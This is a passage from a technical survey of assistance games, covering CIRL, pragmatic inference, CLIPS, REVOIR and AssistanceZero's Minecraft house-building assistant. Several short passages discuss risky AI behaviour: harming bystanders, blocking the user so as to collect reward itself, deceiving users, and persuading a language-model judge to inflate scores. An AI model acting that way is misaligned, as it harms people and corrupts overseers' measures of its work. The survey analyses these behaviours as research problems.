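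Another approach replaces human judgments with empowerment, a general measure of how much influence a person has over what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it to train language-model assistants to take care of the obvious parts of a task. No one has to compare outputs, but empowerment is only a stand-in for what the person wants, and someone who wants a job finished may not care about keeping their options open.

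An agent trained on any of these rewards may serve its user at the expense of others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this in small grid worlds where an assistant helps a user reach a goal while a bystander shares the space. The assistant can move boxes and, in some versions, freeze the bystander in place. A reward based only on the user gives the assistant no reason to avoid freezing the bystander.

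## Assistance games and the interpretation of human actions

An agent trained on a learned reward pursues that reward as if it fully described what people want, even where their judgments left this unclear. In an assistance game, the agent's uncertainty about what people want is part of the problem it has to solve. The person and the assistant share a reward, but it depends on a goal that only the person knows, so the assistant has to learn what the person wants while helping.

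### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\{\mathcal{A}_H,\mathcal{A}_A\},\mathcal{T},\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world, and $\mathcal{A}_H$ and $\mathcal{A}_A$ are the actions available to the person and the assistant. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. $\Theta$ is the set of goals the person might have. At the start, chance draws a state and a goal $\theta$ from the distribution $P_0$, which both players know, but only the person sees $\theta$. From then on, both players see the state and each other's actions, and try to maximise

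$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_{H,t},a_{A,t};\theta)\Big]$$

This is the joint return of an ordinary common-payoff game, averaged over the goals the person might have. The person's policy can use $\theta$, while the assistant's can use only what it has observed.

The person has a reason to teach, and the assistant has a reason to learn, only because their shared reward is higher when the assistant is better informed. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning.

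The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for working out which reward would make someone's observed actions optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it to build a helper. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would if no robot were there, so it doesn't account for them explaining, demonstrating or answering questions.

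### One problem instead of two

Games in which two players hold different private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in.

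The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule for the person, such as "take the broth if you want soup, and otherwise take the onion". The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, which can take $|\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\Theta|$ values. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$, so the assistant doesn't need to store the history that led to that belief.

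The coordinator still has $|\mathcal{A}_H|^{|\Theta|}\,|\mathcal{A}_A|$ options at each step, or 4,096 with four actions per player and five goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduces this to the assistant's four actions. Its algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the assistant's response to anything the person might do. Since the person knows $\theta$, the algorithm can calculate their best action directly instead of searching through rules. In a small cooking game with three recipes, this cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory. The new method also allows for people who make mistakes, provided that their chance of choosing an action depends on how good the action is.

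These solutions describe the best the person and the assistant could do if they agreed on both policies before the person learned the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person's policy. The value of the optimal pair is therefore an upper limit, like a self-play score, and the assistant may fall well short of it with a partner who follows a different policy.

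### Why an expert teaches too little

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show what goes wrong when the person acts as if alone. The person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

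Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the person likes staples very slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour learns from this only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then 0.25, so it chooses 90 staples, which it values at 67.5, over 50 of each, which it values at 50. To this person the 90 staples are worth only 45.9, so the robot's choice loses 4.1, far more than the 0.02 the expert gained by making two staples.

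In the best solution, the person makes one of each item whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas the expert would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. At the lower limit, a total of 92 staples is worth as much as 51 of each item, so $92(1-\theta)=51$.

The researchers also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from a demonstration, using 500 random reward functions. In one example, the expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited both areas of high reward. Across the simulations, robots taught this way chose significantly better routes. The demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the result shows that good teaching helps but doesn't show that people will teach this way.

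### Learning while acting

RLHF and similar methods first fit a reward, then have the agent act on it. The office-supply game also has two stages, because the robot gets no more information after the person's turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot then does best by acting on its average estimate of $\theta$. In the general game, the robot keeps getting information and uses a single policy to decide both what to do and what to find out.

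In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that merging learning and acting in this way leads to useful behaviour that a two-stage agent can't plan. For example, a robot may have to bake a pie without knowing which filling the person wants, while the person is too busy to answer. Every pie needs a crust, so the robot can make one now and leave the filling until it can ask. It asks only when the answer will affect what it does, and it puts off steps that are hard to undo until it has the answer.

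This caution follows from maximising expected reward, so designers do not have to program it separately. The assistant can safely take an action early if it suits every plausible goal, but should postpone one that would ruin the task under some goals if it expects to learn more soon.

In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), the desired behaviour for an agent that learns a reward is to start on ambitious plans but pause before any particular action that would destroy its options. The usual safeguard, a penalty for large changes to the world, would discourage the whole plan, including its harmless first steps. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) lists incentives for deception among the drawbacks of RLHF that assistance games resolve.

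An agent that learns its reward while acting can also ask questions it already knows the answers to. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent finds out whether it should become a banker or a doctor by asking a parent. The mother always says "banker". The agent knows this but still makes a detour to ask her, which lowers its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. It does this because its reward depends on the answers it has actually received. In an assistance game, $\theta$ is fixed before the assistant acts, so an answer the assistant can already predict has no value. This protection depends on the assistant correctly modeling the person's answer as evidence about the goal, not as something that creates it.

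### Pragmatic inference

How much an assistant learns from a person's action depends on why it assumes the person chose that action. Suppose a cook wants to make either soup, which needs onion and broth, or onion rings, which need only onion. The assistant assigns equal probability to each dish and then observes the cook pick up an onion.

A literal observer assumes that the cook picks at random among the ingredients the dish needs. A cook who wants soup would then pick the onion half the time, and a cook who wants rings would always pick it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rings is

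$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac23$$

If the cook had picked the broth, the observer would have been certain of soup.

Suppose the cook wants to be understood, and picks each ingredient with probability proportional to the literal observer's resulting belief in the true goal. If the cook wants soup, that belief is 1/3 after the onion and 1 after the broth, so the cook picks the onion with probability 1/4 and the broth with probability 3/4. A cook who wants rings still always picks the onion.

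A pragmatic observer expects this behaviour. On seeing the onion, this observer believes in rings with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac14}=\frac45$$

Picking the onion is now stronger evidence that the person wants onion rings, because someone who wanted soup would probably have picked the broth. This is pragmatic inference, which means interpreting an action on the assumption that the person chose it partly to inform the observer.

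If the steps continue, a cook who is informing the pragmatic observer picks the onion for soup only 1/6 of the time, which raises the observer's belief in rings after seeing the onion to 6/7. The next round gives 8/9, and in the limit the onion always means rings and the broth always means soup. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this alternation with Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the rows and columns of a table in turn until both have the right totals. The paper shows that many earlier models of teaching and conversation amount to running this procedure for one or two steps, or until it converges.

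They also prove that the final result changes only slightly if the two sides' starting assumptions are close enough, though how close they must be depends on the case. If cooks who want rings reach for the broth by mistake one time in a hundred, the limiting belief, after an onion, that the cook wants rings falls from 1 to about 0.91.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built pragmatic inference into the full assistance game. Their simulated person tries to get the meal made and teaches only so far as that helps. Let $b$ be the assistant's current belief and $Q$ the total reward the team can expect after a given pair of actions. The person then chooses action $a_H$ with probability

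$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_A;\theta)\ \propto\ e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_A;\theta)}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. $Q$ takes into account how the assistant will act once $a_H$ has changed its belief, so an informative action can score well even if it does little for the meal. The assistant uses the same formula to update its belief.

In one example, the person wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. The person does nothing for a turn. A literal robot learns too little from this, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. With four possible recipes and $\beta=5$, a person who acted to teach the robot and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. With a very erratic person ($\beta=1$), the figures were 29% and 24%. These comparisons changed both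 the simulated person and the robot, so they don't isolate the effect of the robot's interpretation.

Pragmatic inference doesn't remove the problem of private conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to request the blue object is a stable convention, but so is pressing blue to request the red one. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, although nothing in the equations favours it. A pair that works together repeatedly could learn which convention it is using. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between the pair's reward and the reward the best joint policy in hindsight would have achieved.

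### Twelve people and two robots

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether real people benefit from a pragmatic robot. Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, prepared virtual meals with two robots, one pragmatic and one literal. The robot moved first, and each player could add one ingredient on each of two turns, so the person could not finish alone. Only the person knew which of the two to five possible recipes they were making. The researchers described the pragmatic robot as a "student" that expected teaching and the literal one as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

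Teams with the pragmatic robot finished more recipes overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08). The advantage was clear only when there were five possible recipes. Participants rated the pragmatic robot higher on fluency, trust, capability, predictability and contribution to the team. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

Each person tried each number of recipes once with each robot, so the five-recipe comparison is based on only 12 attempts per robot. The labels "student" and "observer" may also have influenced the ratings. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary but also write that it provides strong evidence for their approach. The second claim is too strong for a study of this size.

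Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If most people did this, the robots differed mainly in how well they interpreted the same signals. But the game lasted only two turns, and people may find it harder to plan informative actions in a longer task.

### When the person is not teaching

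The pragmatic observer's belief of 4/5 is correct only if the cook is trying to be informative. If the cook is just picking up ingredients, the correct belief is still 2/3, and the observer is overconfident. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to treat a teacher as someone who isn't teaching or the reverse.

How much each mistake matters depends on what the assistant does with its belief. Suppose it can start cooking one of the dishes or wait. Starting the right dish gives a reward of 1, starting the wrong one gives −3, and waiting gives 0. The assistant should start a dish only if the probability it assigns to the cook wanting that dish is above 3/4. After an onion, a literal assistant waits and a pragmatic one starts frying. After broth, both start the soup. If the cook is equally likely to want either dish, the average rewards are as follows.

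| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cook just picks ingredients | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cook chooses informative ingredients | 0.375 | 0.5 |

A literal assistant misses some opportunities with a cook who teaches, but a pragmatic assistant does more damage with a cook who doesn't, because it fries one in three of its onions when the cook wanted soup. With these payoffs, the pragmatic assistant is better only if more than two thirds of cooks teach.

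Milli and Dragan prove that the order of the four results is the same in any common-payoff game. Let $H_0$ be a person who doesn't teach, $H_1$ one who teaches a literal assistant, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the best responses to each. Then

$$U(H_1,A_1)\ge U(H_1,A_0)\ge U(H_0,A_0)\ge U(H_0,A_1)$$

where $U$ is the shared payoff. The first inequality holds because $A_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, and the last because $A_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. The middle one holds because, by assumption, teaching a literal assistant doesn't lower the payoff. So a pragmatic assistant with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal assistant with a person who is.

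They then tested both kinds of inference on recordings of 60 people. Each person moved through grids with tiles in three colours, and each colour could be safe or deduct points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their path, and also earned whatever the learner scored afterwards. A simulated robot guessed from each path which of the eight possible sets of rules was true.

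As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot was better in simulations with ideal teachers, so the model of teaching evidently didn't match how people teach.

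Part of the mismatch came from variation between people. The teaching model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The rest of the loss must have come from something else about real teachers that they couldn't identify.

Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help, and Milli and Dragan prove that it can hurt. A model can improve at predicting actions that already reveal the goal while getting ambiguous ones wrong, and only the ambiguous ones test the robot's inference. Yang and colleagues found a related problem in Overcooked, where prediction accuracy did not distinguish useful human models from useless ones.

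Malik and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the person's behaviour matters more than the robot's interpretation. With four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when the simulated person taught. When the person ignored the robot, teams succeeded 70% of the time if the person made no mistakes and 41% if the person made some. With a flawless teacher, a literal robot that expected perfect play did as well as the pragmatic robots. These results support Milli and Dragan's suggestion to make robots easier to teach instead of making them expect better teaching.

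Both kinds of inference assume that the person knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers someone who is still learning what they like by trying different options. Their early choices partly reflect curiosity, so an assistant that treats those choices as preferences may help with the wrong thing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that an assistant can do harm if the reward it infers is even slightly wrong, and uses empowerment instead of an inferred reward.

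### Combining actions and words

People usually speak as well as act, but what they say is often ambiguous. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person in a grid of locked doors who asks for "the red key" when there are three. The assistant can tell which key they mean from where they are heading and which gem lies behind which door.

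The method, called CLIPS, assumes that the person has a joint plan $\pi$ for both players to reach the goal $g$, follows their own part of it, and mentions some of the assistant's. After each step, the assistant updates its belief:

$$P(g,\pi\mid\text{history})\ \propto\ P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(a_{H,t}\mid s_t,\pi)$$

This expression leaves out terms for how the world changes and when people speak. $u_t$ is what the person said at step $t$. A language model estimates how likely someone with plan $\pi$ is to say it, and a planner estimates how likely that person is to take action $a_{H,t}$. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals and plans it still considers possible.

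The formula deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions. If the assistant treated them as evidence about the joint plan, it might conclude from its own inaction so far that the person had a goal that needed no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems with doors and keys and 25 in a simulated home. They also had 100 people judge the door problems as outside observers. The table shows the average probability each method gave the true goal.

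| | Doors and keys | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human judges | 0.67 | not tested |

Some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal, so a perfect score was impossible. An assistant that took instructions literally needed about 50% more steps than CLIPS. In the door problems, GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could read images, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, but current models are far more capable.

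CLIPS could also help without deciding which goal the person had. When the person asked it to open a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems the person might want. Another time, the person asked for one red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both.

The researchers wrote the problems to cover particular kinds of ambiguity, and a simulated person carried out the rest of each plan. The results show that words and actions together identify a goal much better than either alone, but they don't show how often people give instructions like these. CLIPS also has to check every possible goal and plan, which becomes impractical when there are many, and it can't ask questions.

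### Asking when the answer is worth it

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the assistance game to language-model assistants that can ask. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant's next action would be. The assistant asks only if

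$$V^{\text{ask}}>V^{\text{act}}$$

where both values include the cost to the user of reading and writing messages.

An assistant might receive a request with two possible meanings, one 60% likely and the other 40%. A correct result scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the likelier meaning had a probability of 95%, it should act without asking. If the user can correct a wrong result and doing so also loses only 0.1, acting first is better even at 60%, with an expected value of $0.6+0.4\times0.9=0.96$. If the action can't be undone, the user can't correct the result, and asking is better again.

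In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR made this adjustment, while the other methods needed more clarifications in total when users could correct them. A variant that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty gave answers of similar quality when no corrections were possible, but needed more questions. Some uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do, so resolving it wastes the user's time. Ordinary reasoning models asked for too little clarification, and asked for even less as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort improving the answer to a question they might have misunderstood.

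In a simulated household, the assistant had to cook while respecting preferences such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR's improvement over the trained model therefore came partly from better questioning and partly from the examples.

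REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Language models simulated all the users. REVOIR still worked when the assistant's model of the user differed from the model that played the user, and when the simulated user was deliberately inattentive. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on a perfect human model, but the method has not been tested with real users, who may give vague answers or get tired of being asked.

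## Solving an assistance game with a very large number of goals

Most of the assistance games that researchers have solved are very small. An older exact method ran out of memory with four recipes, and CLIPS has to check every goal and plan that the person might have. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 goals.

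### A house that only one player can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. On every step, each player can stay still, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. That makes over 20,000 possible actions, but few are available at any moment because players can only reach nearby positions. An episode lasts at most 1,500 steps.

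The goal $\theta$ is also a grid of blocks. The researchers took the goals from a collection of houses that people had built for an earlier study, and set some aside for testing. The person sees the goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees only the current blocks and what the person does, and the two can't talk to each other.

Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current grid $s$ into the goal. If a step leads to the grid $s'$, both players receive

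$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

A correct placement or break therefore earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, whoever makes it. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its explanation makes the intended sign clear.)

Most of the $10^{400}$ goals are jumbles of blocks that nobody would build. Real houses have walls and roofs that follow patterns, so a few of the person's actions can reveal a lot about the rest of the house. The assistant can do some jobs with very little information. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has outlined it, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing what the person wants. Players had unlimited blocks, so the assistant couldn't help just by fetching materials.

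### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues began with a behaviour clone of human builders as the assistant's partner. As in Overcooked, a fixed partner turns the game into a single-agent problem, but here the agent can't see the goal. They first tried PPO, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues had used, then their own method, AssistanceZero. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses the assistants had never seen. The clone's actions are the blocks it placed or broke.

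| Assistant | House completed | Clone's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra signal for correct block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
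| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Early in training, an assistant has learned nothing about houses, so nearly every block it places or breaks is wrong. An action that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, which is negative when $p < 1/2$, while doing nothing earns zero. PPO learned to do nothing before it had learned enough about houses to do better. The shared reward made this worse because it also varied with the clone's work, which the assistant could barely influence.

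Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes some of that noise. But the researchers warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant could get more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. The shared reward creates no such incentive, because a correct block gives both players the same reward whoever places it. Even with the altered reward, the best PPO assistant saved the clone only nine actions out of 200.

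### Predicting the goal and planning with it

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game, records how well they turn out, and spends more simulations on the promising ones. The search requires knowing what each move leads to and how good the result is. But in an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see.

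AssistanceZero replaces the missing information with predictions. A single neural network with memory takes the history $h$ of the game so far as input and produces four outputs.

| Output | What it gives | What training pushes it towards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, $\pi^\phi$ | How promising each of the assistant's actions looks | The actions that the search preferred |
| Value, $\hat V$ | The total reward to expect from here on | The reward that actually followed |
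| Goal, $\hat p(\theta)$ | The probability of each block type at each position | The true house |
| Human action, $\hat p(a_H)$ | The probability of each action by the person | What the person actually did |

The network predicts ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all, so it doesn't have to consider houses one by one. These probabilities can represent that each block in a wall could be brick or stone, but not that the whole wall will be one or the other. They are still enough to estimate the reward for a block, because the game scores each block separately. Once the person places a brick, the network can revise its prediction for the rest of the wall.

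At each point in a simulation, the search picks the assistant's action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi^\phi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average total reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favours actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets the weight of this term.

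The search then samples a human action from the network's prediction, computes the new grid, and estimates the reward from the predicted goal. If the network gives a 70% chance that a block should be removed, breaking it has an expected reward of $0.7-0.3=0.4$. When the simulation reaches a situation new to the search, the network's value output is used to estimate the reward from the rest of the game. The simulated human action is also added to the history, so the predicted goal can change during a simulation. This allows the search to account for the benefit of waiting to see what the person does next.

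During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each action. The network then learns by minimising

$$L=\lambda_1 D(\pi^{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi^\phi)+\lambda_2(\hat V-G)^2-\lambda_3\log\hat p(\theta)+\lambda_4 D(\hat p(\theta)\,\|\,\hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta))-\lambda_5\log\hat p(a_H)$$

averaged over the steps of the recorded games. $G$ is the discounted reward that followed, $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the $\lambda$s are weights. Four of the terms train the four outputs in the table. The remaining one, weighted by $\lambda_4$, keeps the goal prediction close to the one the network made when it originally played the game. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network otherwise became too attached to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, removing this term lowered the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%,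 though the error ranges overlap. Without memory, the assistant built nothing useful.

With AssistanceZero, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the number of actions the clone took fell from 200 to 158. The assistant did just as well when it skipped the search at test time and chose actions directly from the policy's output. The search therefore matters during training, when it gives the policy better actions to copy, and AssistanceZero's lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at test time.

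AssistanceZero's lead over PPO seems to come from planning with its goal predictions, not simply from learning what houses look like. The researchers gave some PPO assistants the same goal-prediction task as an extra, and none of these was the best PPO assistant. However, PPO got less practice. The published settings work out to about 4.9 million steps for PPO and 8.2 million for AssistanceZero.

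### Eight models of a human builder

An assistant that does well with a clone may do worse with people, as happened in Overcooked. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models before choosing one for the final assistant. Their data came from five people who built houses in 18 games, playing half the games alone and half with an experienced player who helped without seeing the blueprint.

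Two of the models learned to maximise reward without human data, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were behaviour clones, trained on the solo games, the assisted games or both. The last three combined each clone with planning using piKL, which runs a tree search like the one above but takes its policy from the clone. The larger $c$ is, the more closely the model follows the clone's policy rather than pursuing the reward.

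The table compares the two reward-maximising models with the versions of the other two kinds of model that used all 18 games. Prediction error is the model's average log loss when predicting what people did when playing alone, so lower is better.

| Builder, working alone | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
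| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build far too fast and predict people badly. The clone predicts people best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate over a long game. Adding planning raises the prediction error only slightly and brings the speed close to that of people. This is partly by design, since the researchers tuned $c$ with this comparison in mind. The model completed 60% of the house in five minutes at $c=10$ but only 36% at $c=50$, so they chose $c=30$.

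Judging the models by prediction error alone would have led to the wrong choice, as Yang and colleagues also found in Overcooked. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The models that combined cloning with planning generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst.

Even the best human model plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it doesn't plan to leave work for the assistant or place a block as a hint, as a person might. It may have learned some of this behavior from the assisted games, but an assistant trained with it mostly learns to help someone who builds as if alone. By Milli and Dragan's argument, this is safer than wrongly expecting the person to teach.

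### A study with sixteen people

The researchers chose the clone with planning as the partner for training their final assistant, then compared that assistant with two others trained by imitation. For the first, they had a clone build 10,000 houses, removed the goals from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like a tool that autocompletes code, this assistant acted only when it was confident in its prediction. For the second, they trained the same network further on the experienced helper's actions, as developers do when they fine-tune a chatbot on good answers.

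The imitation-trained assistants hardly helped the simulated builder. It needed 245 actions working alone, 240 or 241 with either of those assistants, and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant.

Sixteen participants then each built one unfamiliar house five times. The first time was for practice. After that, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between participants to balance out their growing familiarity with the house, and nobody told them which helper they had.

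On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these averages. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when working alone (p < .05, one-sided).

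Sixteen people are enough to show that the assistant helped, but too few to measure precisely how much work it saved. The 0.9-point gap between the assistant and the expert is large on a five-point scale. Laidlaw and colleagues call it sizeable, although earlier in the paper they describe the assistant as nearly as helpful as the expert.

The fine-tuned assistant was also at a disadvantage because it had only nine games of expert help to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the best use of these games. More demonstrations might have helped, but each one takes an expert's time. AssistanceZero could practise on as many simulated games as the researchers could run, which required a simulator, a collection of houses and a model of the builder.

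### Learning from corrections

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

The assistant does this without a programmed rule, by treating the person's breaking of a block as evidence about the goal. Suppose the network gives each block in the top row an 80% chance of belonging to the house. Breaking one is then worth $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. If the person breaks a block and the estimate for its neighbours drops to 10%, breaking each neighbour becomes worth $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the assistant removes them.

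An agent with memory could also learn to respond to corrections under a learned reward, but in an assistance game the reason to do so is built into the task. The evidence that the assistant responds to corrections consists of examples and participants' comments. The researchers didn't report how often corrections worked, or how often the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from one.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

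Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an assistant with full RLHF. They compared theirs with one trained by fine-tuning, which is only the first stage of RLHF. They argue that people would find it hard to judge single actions in Minecraft, since more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear whether a step left is better than a step up. They also note that fine-tuning alone can perform nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

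Single actions are hard for people to judge, but longer stretches of play are easier. The Interactive Agents Team had raters mark moments of progress in recordings, and raters could do the same for house building. The study shows that an assistance game can produce a much better assistant than imitation from very little data, but without that comparison it doesn't show that RLHF would have done worse.

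The method also depends on a known format for goals. The network can learn to predict the house because every goal is a grid of blocks and the training program has the right answer. A program can also score the result by counting the correct blocks. Most requests people make of an assistant have neither a fixed format nor a score that a program can calculate. The researchers wrote the reward for building the house by hand. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, which announces an open-source Minecraft demo based on AssistanceZero, describes the approach as learning from human actions instead of hand-written rewards, but this is true only of how the assistant learns about a particular house.

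### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train language models in the same way. The assistant would send messages instead of placing blocks, and the state would be the conversation so far. The goal would be a written description of a task or, for programming, a set of tests that the finished code must pass. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

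They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than on how good the next answer looks. They also expect less deception, because an assistant that tricked the simulated user into thinking the task was finished would still get a low reward from a judge who knew the task. Hidden tests would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

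The argument about deception depends on how hard the judge is to deceive. Persuasion can't raise a score computed by counting blocks, but it might raise one given by a language model, and training could then reward whatever persuades the model. Hidden tests are closer to the Minecraft reward, though code can pass a test without doing what the user wanted.

Part of this proposal already exists. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), only the simulated user has access to the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. The assistant can ask for clarification, give one answer, or give several answers that cover different meanings. It also receives numbers that set the penalties in the reward, so a single model can learn to behave differently when those penalties change.

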